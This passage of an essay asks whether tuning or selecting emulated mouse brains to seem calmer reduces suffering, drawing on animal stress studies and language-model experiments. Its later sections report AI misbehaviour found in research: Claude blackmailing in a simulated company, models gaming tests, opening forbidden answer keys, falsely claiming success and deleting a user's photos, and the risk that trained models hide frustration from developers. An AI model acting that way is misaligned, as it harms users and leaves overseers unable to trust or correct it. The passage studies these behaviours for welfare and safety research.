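The share under tuning therefore depends on how the programmers happened to write the model. If they measured $x$ in units ten times as large, its slope would be 2 instead of 0.2, and the share would rise from 4 to 80 percent without any change in the mouse they started from. Popular variants of gradient descent reduce this dependence. One called Adam divides each parameter's steps by the size of its recent slopes, so its first step would move $x$ and $y$ equally far, giving a share of about 17 percent. A report of how much the squealing fell therefore omits something important if it doesn't name the optimizer.

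The slopes can also change during fitting. For the mouse with the stuck sensor, the share of the calm that is reduced suffering starts at 10 percent and shrinks toward zero as the connection to its voice weakens.

The share can also be negative if one parameter affects both suffering and gain, as the midbrain's output may. Suppose that raising $y$, now standing for that output, by one unit raises $k$ by 1.3 but lowers $s$ by 0.3. The effect on squealing is still 1, so the tuning takes exactly the same steps as before. But the share is now

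$$\frac{0.2\times0.2-0.3\times1}{0.2^2+1^2}=-25\%$$

and suffering rises as the mouse gets quieter. The squealing falls on the same schedule in both cases, so the team's record of squealing would look the same.

Tuning can therefore change how much suffering a given amount of squealing indicates. Before tuning, mice on the list that squealed at 31 percent of the typical rate suffered, on average, at 79 percent of the typical level. The tuned mouse squeals at the same rate but suffers at 96 percent of the typical level. Anyone who used the old chart would overestimate the relief from tuning by a factor of about five on a logarithmic scale.

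Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure "causal" Goodhart. Unlike the regressional and extremal kinds, it requires someone to intervene in the system. In one version, "intermediary intervention", the person alters something between the goal and the measure, for example by lowering the gain. In another, "metric manipulation", the person sets the measure directly, as a teacher does by changing a grade, or as a team would by muting the virtual mouse's voice. The remaining kind, "adversarial" Goodhart, involves an agent with goals of its own. It is hard to see how this would apply to a mouse that doesn't know why the team deletes runs, but an emulated person who knew that complaining led to deletion would have an obvious reason to keep quiet.

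### Whether choosing from a list is safer

Run selection therefore looks safer than tuning, and some theory supports this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a small correction, two theorems that Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 about reward functions, which score the behavior of a learning system. A proxy is "hackable" if it ever ranks two options in the opposite order from the true goal. When the options form a finite list, some proxy always differs from the goal without reversing any of its rankings, except in a degenerate case. When the options vary continuously, as parameters do in tuning, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all options exactly as the goal does or treats them all as equal.

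The theorems are about rewards, but the geometric reason they hold also applies to brains. Unless the slopes of $s$ and $e$ point in the same direction, some small change lowers one and raises the other. In the two-parameter mouse, raising $x$ by 1 and lowering $y$ by 0.3 cuts squealing by about 10 percent and increases suffering by about 22 percent. Plain gradient tuning lowers both parameters, so it wouldn't take that step. An evolutionary search that tries random changes and keeps those that reduce squealing might well do so.

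In the finite case, some harmless proxy is guaranteed to exist for a given list of mice, but squealing is unlikely to be that proxy. In the first example, 100 mice form 4,950 pairs, and squealing would rank about 1,700 of those pairs in the wrong order.

Experiments with language models also give a mixed picture. Gao and colleagues treated a large text-scoring model as the true judge and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then improved a language model's answers against the proxies, by picking the best of many answers or by training. With both methods, the true score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. The simple formula with normal errors can't produce that fall, so they attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart. At the same proxy score, the two methods had fairly similar true scores. Training had a larger gap between proxy and true scores at first, but its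 true score peaked higher.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates a small example in which selection ends up worse than a stand-in for flexible training. There are five possible answers, and the proxy scores the rarest one highest, though it is nearly worthless. Average true quality starts at 0.31. Selection first raises it to about 0.68, but as the pool of candidates grows, it falls toward 0.10. Under the stand-in for training, it peaks at about 0.67 and has fallen to 0.40 where Wahi stops. Some of the difference comes from where each calculation ends, and with another proxy both methods lower true quality from the start. Wahi concludes that neither method is safer in general.

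*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. It shows that gradient training for a limited time is barely affected when a proxy misjudges only outcomes that are very improbable at the start. Some other errors even help, by steering training away from mediocre outcomes where it would otherwise stall. Very strict selection is vulnerable to rare errors because it favors the outcomes where they occur, as it did with the mute mice.

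The safer method for the mouse team depends on what is wrong with the model. If the voice connection is cut in a few versions, picking the single quietest mouse from a long list is a bad idea. Briefly tuning an intact mouse is safer because it may never get near that fault. If the voice connection is intact but has a much steeper slope than anything in the pain circuit, tuning will mostly weaken the voice, so it is safer to choose from a list of mice that differ a lot in how much pain they are in.

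## What happened to animals bred or judged for calm behavior

No one can yet test these estimates on an emulated mouse, but people have long selected living animals for calm behavior. In some cases, researchers also measured something they hadn't used to select the animals, usually a stress hormone. If the hormone falls along with the fearful behavior, the animals probably feel less fear rather than just showing less of it.

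When something frightens a mammal, cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of its brain, signal the pituitary gland just below. The pituitary releases the hormone ACTH, which makes the adrenal glands, near the kidneys, release corticosteroids. The main corticosteroid is cortisol in most mammals and corticosterone in mice and rats. A faster response runs through the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart and raise norepinephrine in the blood.

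### Foxes bred to be friendly

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first 40 years. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team graded the foxes. Those that fled or bit went into the lowest class, those that put up with petting but weren't friendly went into the middle class, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people ranked higher. By the sixth generation, the team had to add a new top class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters.

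That top class held 18 percent of pups by the tenth generation and 70 to 80 percent by the late 1990s. The team chose breeding animals on tameness alone and didn't train them. It typically let no more than 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females breed.

Breeders selected the foxes for calm behavior rather than hormone levels, but their hormones changed too. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids was slightly more than half that of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, it had halved again. Their adrenal glands also responded less sharply to emotional stress. Tame pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks in other foxes.

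Later measurements mostly agree. *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes* (Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight vixens from the tame line, eight from a line bred for aggression and eight unselected ones responded to being shut in carriers for ten minutes. Cortisol rose in the aggressive and unselected foxes, but in the tame foxes it started lower and did not rise significantly. *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis* (Alexandrovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2023), with 11 foxes per group, found that stress raised cortisol in tame foxes less than in the others, and that tame and unselected foxes had similar resting levels. The evidence is therefore stronger for a weaker stress response than for a lower resting level.

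This is the best evidence that selecting on behavior can change the state behind it, but it isn't conclusive. A fox could have less cortisol because it is less afraid, or because its glands produce less for the same amount of fear. *Fear and Foxes* helps a little by reporting that tame foxes also have less ACTH in their blood. If only the adrenal glands had weakened, ACTH would probably have risen, because low cortisol normally prompts the pituitary to release more. So the change is probably in the pituitary or the brain.

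The grading system probably also helped. A fox that froze in terror while somebody stroked it would have reached the middle class at best. To do better, it had to seek people out, which is hard for a frightened fox. Selecting the mouse emulations that squeal least provides no such safeguard, because a mouse frozen with fear scores as well as a contented one. A team could also give credit for things that frightened mice seldom do, such as eating in the open, but an algorithm that can change any parameter might produce that behavior in frightened mice too.

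### What the critics dispute

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. A 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter there holding a fox. Belyaev also preferred unusually calm foxes when he picked his founders. Friendly foxes already existed, so the large change in the population after ten generations of selection is less surprising.

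Lord and colleagues mainly dispute the "domestication syndrome", the idea that breeding for tameness also produces floppy ears, white patches and curled tails. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) also rejects tameness as the explanation. Stress hormones are largely separate from this dispute. Lord and colleagues accept that the fox lines differ in fearfulness, and suggest that the tame foxes may have a longer breeding season because they are less afraid.

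Lord and colleagues' point about chance is more relevant. Both the tame and the unselected foxes descend from few animals, and there is only one tame line, so some of the hormone difference could come from random genetic drift. Gulevich and colleagues cite studies in which rats bred for tameness also had less corticosterone than rats bred for aggression, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. But that comparison has no unselected group, so the aggressive rats could account for part of the gap. Lord and colleagues also suspect unconscious bias, since the experimenters could see a fox's ears and coat while judging its behavior. That could have affected which foxes they bred, though it wouldn't change the results of a blood test.

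A bigger limitation for emulations is that the foxes became calmer about people, but not necessarily about anything else, so a tame fox might greet its keeper happily and still be badly off for the rest of the day. Trut's group sold some of its foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders, whom animal-rights groups had pressed to develop animals that don't suffer stress in captivity. In *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) describe a Finnish test in which foxes from the tame line had lower cortisol and less stress-induced fever, but the benefit concerned contact with people. They conclude that domestication doesn't remove an animal's basic needs, and that fur farms can't substantially reduce the harm from restricted movement without replacing their cages.

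The same may be true of the mouse a team would scan. *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice* (2026) explains that breeding has made laboratory mice less openly afraid of humans but left much of their natural behavior intact.

Dogs have lived with people much longer, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Similar behavioral but different endocrine responses to conspecific interactions* cites a study in which researchers briefly separated both wolves and dogs from their packs. The wolves showed more outward stress, but hormone levels rose in both. The animals also went through other events, such as seeing a strange object, so the separation may not have caused the rise. In an earlier study, dogs separated from their companions had no increase in hormone levels.

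### Sheep that were calm once

Researchers have also bred a calm line and a nervous line of Merino sheep, based on how lambs reacted to people and to isolation at 12 weeks. The lines differ in a gene involved in making serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Kitagawa, Maloney and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural and physiological responses to stressors in sheep*, looked for this difference in 160 adult sheep from outside the lines. They picked nine with two copies of the "calm" version and nine with two copies of the "nervous" version, then tested each sheep twice in an open arena and alone in a box.

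The sheep with the nervous version were more agitated in the box the first time, but not the second. They showed no difference in behavior in the arena or in cortisol. The researchers then regrouped the same 18 sheep by how agitated they had been in the box, and again found no difference in cortisol. The agitated sheep did warm up more when dogs accompanied the walk back to the paddock, so their behavior had some relation to their physical state.

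This is weak evidence about what the breeding did to hormones, because the groups were small and the sheep weren't from the bred lines, but it does show the danger of relying on one test. When the researchers repeated the box test, the nine sheep that had been calmest were no calmer than the other nine. Part of the original difference was probably luck, and the box was also no longer new to the sheep. Similarly, a team that kept the mice that squealed least in one run would keep some that were quiet by chance, and would discover this only by running them again. Even a repeatable difference may be limited to one setting. *Temperament Behaviours in Individually Tested Sheep* found no relation between how sheep behaved when tested alone and how they behaved in company.

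Kitagawa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sheep with a stronger hormonal response to stress tended to withdraw, which would have made them look calm.

### Quiet animals with strong hormonal responses

Many biologists explain this with coping styles, a distinction developed by Koolhaas and colleagues. Proactive animals try to fight, escape or otherwise control a threat, while reactive animals tend to go still and wait. *A Review of the Effects of Stress on Dairy Cattle Behaviour* describes a classic study in which aggressive mice fled after losing a fight and worked to avoid electric shocks, while less aggressive mice mostly withdrew and stopped moving.

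According to *Central corticotropin releasing factor and social stress*, reactive animals also tend to have a stronger response in the system that releases cortisol, while proactive animals tend to have a stronger sympathetic nervous system response.

Selecting quiet mice would tend to keep reactive mice, whose cortisol system responds most strongly to stress. If cortisol is the better guide to suffering, suffering and gain would then be negatively correlated, and selection could backfire. If the sympathetic response is the better guide, the active mice suffer more and the same selection looks humane. The two markers can conflict for the same mice, and neither measures how a mouse feels.

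The tame foxes don't fit the reactive pattern. Gulevich and colleagues report that the foxes have less norepinephrine in their blood as well as less cortisol, and the friendliest ones approach people instead of going still. This makes it more likely that the tame foxes really are less afraid.

Coping styles are also only tendencies. *Personality Research in Mammalian Farm Animals* mentions a study of red junglefowl that did not find the expected link. *Behavioral, physiological, and genetic drivers of coping in a non-human primate* (2024) says it is still "astoundingly challenging" to determine how behavior and stress physiology are connected.

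### Horses that stand still

Foxes became calm through breeding, which is a form of selection. Horses often become calm through training, which is closer to tuning because it changes an individual animal.

In *An assessment of the aversive nature of an animal management procedure (clipping)*, Yarnell, Hall and Billett (2013) studied ten riding horses, five that usually stood quietly while being clipped and five that usually resisted. An operator ran clippers with the blades removed over each horse for ten minutes, exposing it to the noise and vibration without cutting its coat. Twenty students, who didn't know which group each horse belonged to, scored videos of the horses from 1 (very relaxed) to 5 (very restless). The researchers also measured heart rate, cortisol in saliva and eye temperature, which can rise under stress as blood flow changes.

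| Average, with standard deviation | Quiet horses | Resisting horses |
|---|---|---|
| Restlessness during clipping (1 to 5) | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 3.5 ± 0.9 |
| Cortisol 5 minutes before (ng/ml) | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 2.7 ± 0.5 |
| Cortisol 20 minutes after the start (ng/ml) | 6.3 ± 5.4 | 4.3 ± 2.3 |

The resisting horses had higher heart rates by the end of the clipping, possibly because they were moving more. Cortisol didn't differ significantly between the groups, though the quiet horses had the higher average. Eye temperature rose in both groups, peaking about 3.6°C above the first reading.

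Yarnell and colleagues' conclusion that all the horses found the clipping unpleasant is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With only five horses per group and such a wide spread in cortisol, the true difference between the groups could easily be in either direction. The quiet group's rise wasn't statistically significant on its own, and one or two horses may account for most of it. The researchers also didn't test the horses in the same barn without clippers, so some of the stress could have come from being tied up and having their mouths swabbed.

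Carol Hall, one of the researchers, suggested in The Horse's *Is Clipping Still Stressful for Well-Behaved Horses?* that people have rewarded trained horses for accepting things quietly, and that this tends to override their desire to escape. If so, the training changed the horses' behavior without removing their reason for wanting to escape.

Squibb, Griffin and colleagues (2018), in *Poker Face*, tested 46 horses. A handler led each one toward a blue tarpaulin on the ground and, in a separate test, toward a frame hung with plastic streamers, with three minutes allowed for each. About 96 percent crossed the tarpaulin and 62 percent went through the streamers. The researchers found no significant relationship between crossing time and heart rate, variation between heartbeats or eye temperature, although horses that crossed quickly should have had slower hearts and cooler eyes if willing horses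 were calmer. Horses that refused by moving about showed much the same stress responses as those that refused by standing still, so the coping-style pattern did not appear either.

The study is good evidence that compliance is an unreliable measure of stress in an individual horse, but not that the two are unrelated. Slower horses tended to have slightly faster hearts, with a correlation between crossing time and heart rate of 0.25 for the tarpaulin and 0.22 for the streamers. The researchers had heart data for only about 30 horses per test, so both results are compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation above 0.5. The obstacles also may not have stressed most of the horses very much, since their eyes were about 0.2°C cooler on average after each test than before.

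Equipment can also suppress a horse's behavior directly. *Infrared Thermography in the Study of Animals’ Emotional Responses* describes an experiment in which Fenner and colleagues tightened horses' nosebands until there was no room for a finger underneath. The horses chewed, licked and yawned less or not at all, and these behaviors returned once the researchers took the nosebands off. While the nosebands were tight, the horses' heart rate and eye temperature rose, so they were probably more stressed even though their mouths moved less.

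### Why stress hormones are imperfect markers

Cortisol tracks arousal, not suffering as such. The body also uses it to manage energy, and Yarnell and colleagues point out that its level changes with exercise and time of day. A mouse excited by a potential mate may have as much corticosterone as a frightened one. Cortisol also responds slowly. In the clipped horses, it peaked ten minutes after the clipping stopped, so it couldn't show which moments the horses disliked most.

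Eye temperature responds faster, but it can miss differences that other measures pick up. Martins and Silva (2022), in *Use of Infrared Thermography to Assess Body Temperature*, found that eye temperature didn't vary in dressage horses whose behavior during exercise varied. By contrast, in *Behavioral and physiological indicators of stress in horses* (2025), eye temperature differed between two kinds of session in one week of a program, while cortisol and behavior didn't. Heart rate can also disagree with behavior. *The Effect of Human–Horse Interactions on Equine Behaviour, Physiology, and Welfare* describes horses whose heart rate rose when people stroked them, with no visible change in behavior, and others in which riding and leading affected behavior more than heart rate.

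Markers are most convincing when several agree and nobody selected on any of them, as with Belyaev's foxes. If he had bred for low cortisol, he might have ended up with frightened foxes with weak adrenal glands.

Cortisol would be a further problem for an emulation team. The adrenal glands are outside the brain, so a brain scan wouldn't include them and the builders would have to write that part of the model themselves. If they fitted it to recordings of calm mice, virtual corticosterone could become as misleading as the squeals. Recording the hypothalamic cells that start the response would be better, since a whole-brain scan would include them, although they also respond to more than suffering.

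### Why breeding is safer than fitting

Belyaev's team could only choose among the foxes that were born. Trut reports that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter. Judging by the foxes' hormone levels, much of that inherited variation was in fear itself, so choosing friendly foxes also meant choosing less fearful ones.

Foxes that felt fear but couldn't show it were probably rare. Genes that affect the brain often affect the rest of the body too, which is how Belyaev explained the other changes in his foxes. A mutation that stopped fear from causing flight might well have caused other defects that made a fox less likely to survive and raise pups. A mute fox would also have been at a disadvantage, because the top-rated foxes were expected to whine.

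Fitting has few of these limits. An algorithm can reduce one connection to zero and leave everything else unchanged, and the resulting emulated mouse only has to match the recordings. It can also try thousands of candidates quickly, whereas the fox experiment took 40 years and 45,000 foxes.

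## What happened when language models were trained to express less distress

Researchers have already used such algorithms to reduce expressed distress in language models, which are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In several cases, they also checked whether anything inside the model had changed. These are the most direct tests so far of tuning against expressed distress, but a language model is very unlike a brain, and it learned to write distressed text from what people had written. When these researchers call a model frustrated, they mean that it writes frustrated text or that its internal activity resembles the activity that goes with such text, and they don't claim that it feels anything.

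### Gemma under repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied Gemma 3, a language model from Google. They gave it impossible puzzles and ordinary questions, and rejected every answer with a reply such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 10 based on its most negative phrase, and the researchers counted 5 or more as high frustration. In the longest puzzle conversations, the average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Over 70 percent of these conversations reached high frustration, compared with below 1 percent for models other than Gemma and Google's related Gemini. Some of Gemma's replies broke down into rows of sad faces.

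Rejection affected Gemma's frustration more than failure did. When the researchers replied "Okay" or "Go on" instead of rejecting its answer, its frustration stayed flat, although it still hadn't solved the puzzle. Gemma's own earlier replies also mattered, because a language model takes the whole conversation as input for each new reply. When those replies were hidden, about 14 percent of its replies to puzzles were highly frustrated by the fifth turn, compared with about 80 percent in the ordinary setup.

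Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text and then train it further to act as an assistant. Before this second stage, Gemma and two other models, Qwen and OLMo, were about equally prone to frustrated writing. The second stage made Gemma more prone to it and the other two less prone. So the calm of Qwen and OLMo is also partly a result of training. Soligo and colleagues didn't measure what that training did inside them.

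### Training on 280 pairs of replies

To get calm replies from Gemma, the researchers added reassurance to the conversation, such as telling it that solving a puzzle and proving it impossible were both wins. Even then, 10.5 percent of its replies were highly frustrated. The researchers then made a target for tuning, in effect by run selection, keeping only conversations that scored 0 or 1 for frustration throughout. They deleted the reassurance and paired 280 of the calm replies with frustrated replies to the same questions.

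They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of gradient-based tuning. For each pair, it lowers

$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)}-\ln\frac{\pi(f)}{\pi_0(f)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(c)$ and $\pi(f)$ are the probabilities the model gives to the calm and frustrated replies, and $\pi_0$ denotes the original model's probabilities. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the calm reply becomes more probable relative to the frustrated one. The formula has no term for frustration, so if the calm replies also tend to be shorter or more decisive, the training will favor those traits too.

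Direct preference optimization (DPO) cut the average share of highly frustrated replies from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. It also reduced frustration on ordinary questions, although all 280 training pairs were about number puzzles. The model did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding.

The researchers trained another copy of Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary examples, but its frustration didn't fall. Training on a different set of calm replies, written in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, raised it slightly. This seems to be partly because the replies got longer. In one test, Gemma's replies averaged 447 words originally, 433 after DPO, and 836 and 1,074 after the two kinds of imitation. A longer reply has more room for a frustrated phrase, and the scoring counted only the worst one.

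But training a model to imitate calm replies can work. Neil Shah, supervised by David Africa, took conversations in which Gemma had become highly frustrated, replaced its last reply with a calm one, and trained Gemma on 1,868 such examples. Afterwards, none of its replies were highly frustrated, even after 20 rejections. Shah had also given Gemma a command for deleting itself if it got too frustrated. Gemma used the command by the twentieth turn in 49 percent of mathematics conversations before training and in none afterwards. These changes are large, but Shah reported no internal measurements, so the training could have changed only how Gemma expressed itself.

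Another of Shah's tests shows how averages can mislead when some conversations end early. When the user rejected answers encouragingly ("You're getting closer!") rather than neutrally, Gemma deleted itself about a quarter as often on mathematics puzzles, but it was more frustrated in the conversations that reached turn 20. Shah suggests that the encouragement bottled up the frustration. A simpler explanation is that, under neutral rejection, Gemma had already ended the most frustrated conversations, so they were missing from the average.

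DPO was also better at preventing frustration than at ending it. Soligo and colleagues took replies that scored 7 or more, cut off the last 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), reworded the rest and had the models continue. The DPO model's continuations were still highly frustrated 38 percent of the time. This was less often than the original assistant's, but about as often as those of Gemma before its assistant training. The equivalent in an emulation would be a mouse that no longer starts thrashing in its empty cage but keeps thrashing if the team restarts it mid-episode. The team would miss this if it always started the emulation from a calm state.

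### Looking inside Gemma

Soligo and colleagues worried that they had only suppressed the expression of frustration, so they looked for changes inside the model. Gemma processes text in 62 steps, called layers. They reasoned that if DPO had changed only the wording, training just the last layers should work. But training the last 20 layers was not enough, and training layers 40 to 50 had little effect. Training only a few middle layers, either 25 to 30 or 30 to 35, worked nearly as well as training all of them.

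This is fairly good evidence that the change went deeper than the final choice of words, but it doesn't establish what the middle layers contribute. A mouse's midbrain is also well upstream of its voice, and weakening the midbrain's output would quiet the animal without relieving its pain.

Soligo and colleagues also measured emotion in the models' internal layers. A language model's final step turns its internal activity into a score for every possible next token, and applying that step to an earlier layer shows which words the activity there already favors. The researchers did this for about 1,200 emotion words and compared the scores with those in ordinary conversations. In the original Gemma, negative emotion words scored higher than usual even before the first frustrated phrase, and peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal. When the DPO model processed the same frustrated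 conversations, the peak was only about 0.5.

Both models read the same text, so the DPO model's lower scores can't simply be a result of its having written something calmer. But the scores measure how strongly the model's activity favors emotion words, and DPO had just trained the model away from replies full of them. The scores might therefore have fallen even if some deeper state had stayed the same. Recording the midbrain cells that prepare a mouse's squeal would have the same problem, because those cells act before the voice does but are still part of expression. Soligo and colleagues say that hidden emotions are hard to detect without some ground truth besides the tone of the text.

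They also suggest that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns are a sign that it can't manage its output strategically, which would make hidden frustration less likely. This is some reassurance against deliberate concealment, but suppression can happen without a strategy, as it did in the mouse with the stuck sensor.

### A placebo for training

Soligo and colleagues didn't test whether DPO with an unrelated goal would also have made Gemma calmer. Another experimenter, ebt005, included such a control in a project called the Digital Grimace Scale, described in *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The experiment used an older and smaller Gemma, which answered 600 multiple-choice science questions. For the 573 it got right, it received a hostile message falsely saying it was wrong. Another model then scored 3,499 of its replies for distress.

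ebt005 trained two copies of the model with identical settings. One learned to prefer the less distressed of two replies. The other, the placebo, learned to prefer the shorter reply, whatever its tone. On new questions, distressed language fell by 65.8 percent in the first copy and by 34.2 percent in the placebo. A goal unrelated to calm therefore had about half the effect, and without the placebo, an experimenter might have credited the whole drop to the training against distress. Length probably doesn't explain the DPO result of Soligo and colleagues, because their model's replies stayed about as long as before, but a placebo could have revealed other side effects.

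The experiment also measured how far the model's preferred answer led the alternatives, a sign of its confidence. This margin differed between hostile and neutral conditions, and the difference was as large after training against distress as before. Distressed language was the only one of six outcomes that this training changed more than the placebo did.

Suppression might look much like this, with the distressed words gone and the rest of the reaction still in place. But very little follows from the result, because the training removed less than 80 percent of the distressed language, the minimum set before the experiment began. For that reason, ebt005 reports the other comparisons without treating them as a clean test. There was also little distress to begin with, with an average score of 1.4 out of 10 and a maximum of 4. In 28 percent of the training pairs, the preferred reply committed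 to an answer and the other didn't, so the training also encouraged commitment. Confidence is also a doubtful marker of distress, since even a calm person has some reason to doubt an answer after being told it is wrong.

### Internal patterns that stand for emotions

A better marker would be an internal pattern that affects more than the choice of emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, found candidates in 2026. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) recounts how the team identified patterns for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested some of them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's activity while it runs. In a simulated company, Claude resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" pattern and subtracting the "calm"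 one raised the rate to 72 percent, and the opposite steering lowered it to zero. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) adds that steering toward desperation also raised the rate at which the model gamed its tests from 5 to 70 percent.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions". The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that goes too far. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no such reorganization in Claude. They also point out that the same human emotion produces different brain activity each time, so a single consistent pattern looks to them more like knowledge of what "desperate" means. Jhaveri and colleagues reply, in effect, that a pattern that makes a model act desperately is more than knowledge of what the word means.

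The steering results support Jhaveri and colleagues on behavior, because just knowing a word wouldn't obviously lead to blackmail. But the psychologists' objection still matters for anyone using such a pattern as a marker of distress, because a lower reading after training could mean that the model is in a different state or that it is just using the concept less.

### Giving both models the same conversation

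Jhaveri and colleagues wanted to know whether training had changed more than how Gemma writes. Gemma's replies become part of the conversation it processes next, so calmer replies alone could lower its internal readings, even if any given text would still produce the same readings as before training.

To rule this out, they put the untrained model through seven rejections, then gave the same conversation, token for token, to each trained model. They measured internal patterns for frustration and desperation using probes (simple detectors) built from other examples and not used to train any of the models. They also gave each model a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key or falsely claiming to have solved the puzzle. In the untrained model, seven rejections raised the frustration reading by 1.21 standard deviations and the desperation reading by 1.42.

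Three of the models were trained to imitate Gemma's own correct solutions to math problems, in a calm or neutral tone, with or without examples of finding and fixing mistakes. A fourth was trained to have a joyful character, and a fifth was trained on invented documents that present failure as a normal part of long efforts. The table shows how much lower each scored than the untrained model on the same conversations.

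| Training | Frustration reading | Desperation reading | Frustration in the reply (0 to 10) | Misbehavior (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions, with mistakes fixed | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.47 | 18.5 |
| Neutral solutions, with mistakes fixed | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 16.3 |
| Calm solutions only | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 11.7 |
| Joyful character | 0.66 | 0.37 | 2.02 | 29.2 |
| Documents about failure | 1.07 | 0.43 | 1.19 | 39.1 |

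All the internal readings fell, so the training had changed more than the text that the models reread. But most of the readings fell by much less than rejection had raised them. Even the largest fall in desperation was under a third of the rise that rejection had caused.

How calm the replies sounded also didn't reliably indicate how much the internal readings had changed. With mistake-fixing included, the calm solutions reduced expressed frustration about twice as much as the neutral ones, but the desperation reading fell by about the same amount in both cases. The joyful character produced the calmest replies, so choosing by replies alone would have favored it, but the documents about failure produced the lowest internal readings. Jhaveri and colleagues trained each of these last two models only once, so the exact ranking may not hold up.

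The untrained model misbehaved 65 percent of the time after seven rejections and 49 percent of the time after seven neutral replies. Training on neutral solutions cut the first figure by 16 points and the second by about 18. This training made the model better behaved in general, so the drop after rejection isn't evidence of less frustration. Only the joyful character and the documents about failure clearly reduced the extra misbehavior that rejection caused.

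Those two models also became worse at correcting errors. The one with the joyful character caught 24.5 percent of planted mistakes, compared with 40.5 percent for the untrained model. Perhaps a model that overlooks its mistakes has less to be frustrated about, though Jhaveri and colleagues didn't test this. A team fitting a mouse brain emulation could similarly make it calmer by damaging its ability to notice danger.

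After adjusting for the number of rejections, a rise of one standard deviation in either probe reading went with about 31 percent higher odds of misbehavior, whereas the frustration a judge could see in the reply didn't predict misbehavior. However, steering the model toward desperation didn't make it misbehave more. The steering was weak, so the internal pattern could still cause misbehavior, but it may only accompany the cause. All the results come from a single model, and Jhaveri and colleagues cite other work in which Gemma 3 was one of two models, out of seven, whose hidden good or bad states had no robust effect on later choices.

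### A state that models did not report

A model's failure to report distress can be misleading even when nobody has trained it to be calm. In an earlier experiment, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found an activity pattern that separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of fear or sadness. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this pattern to the activity of three models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Removing the trained habit of denying feelings didn't help in the two models where Ferrara tried it.

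Yet a probe distinguished the pain pattern from a sadness pattern almost perfectly, and the pain pattern strongly affected the largest model's behavior. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80 percent of trials with the pain pattern and at most 29 percent with the sadness pattern. With some extra training, the two smaller models learned to report the pattern correctly every time, so the information was available to them. In the terms used for the mouse, the model's expression gain was close to zero by this measure.

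The pattern did show up in other ways. When Ferrara had a model complete the words "I feel:", it wrote about guilt and failure but never about physical pain. An artificial pattern may also be harder to report than a state that arises on its own. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely only on a model's own report.

Soligo and colleagues warn that training a more capable model to express less frustration might teach it to hide the frustration and still act on it, so its developers would lose a warning sign. Jhaveri and colleagues have a similar concern about training such states out of a model. Both groups are mainly worried about safety. For an emulated mouse, the corresponding risk is that the team stops looking for the cause of its pain.

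### What an emulation team could borrow

The methods in these experiments carry over to emulations better than the results do. A team working on a mouse emulation could tune a second copy toward something irrelevant, such as longer bouts of grooming, and see how much its squealing fell anyway. It could also adapt the identical-history test. A thrashing mouse feels itself hit the walls, so a mouse that has stopped thrashing receives gentler signals from its body. To separate this effect from the tuning's direct effect on the brain, the team could record everything the original emulation sensed during an episode, play it back to the tuned one, and compare activity in their pain circuits. The tuned mouse would feel bumps that didn't match its movements, which might be unpleasant if emulations can suffer. Most importantly, the marker should have played no part in the tuning, and it should measure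 something that happens before the brain prepares a squeal.

The drop in Gemma's internal readings is much less relevant to an emulated mouse. Gemma could already write calm replies when somebody reassured it, and DPO may just have made that its usual way of responding. A mouse with a stuck heat sensor may have no calm mode to switch to, and the change in Gemma is not evidence that tuning would repair the sensor.

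The mouse team has a clear advantage because it could test its marker in real mice first, and check that the marker stays high when a mouse is hurt but unable to move. Gemma has no living original against which to test a frustration probe.

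## What selection records can show

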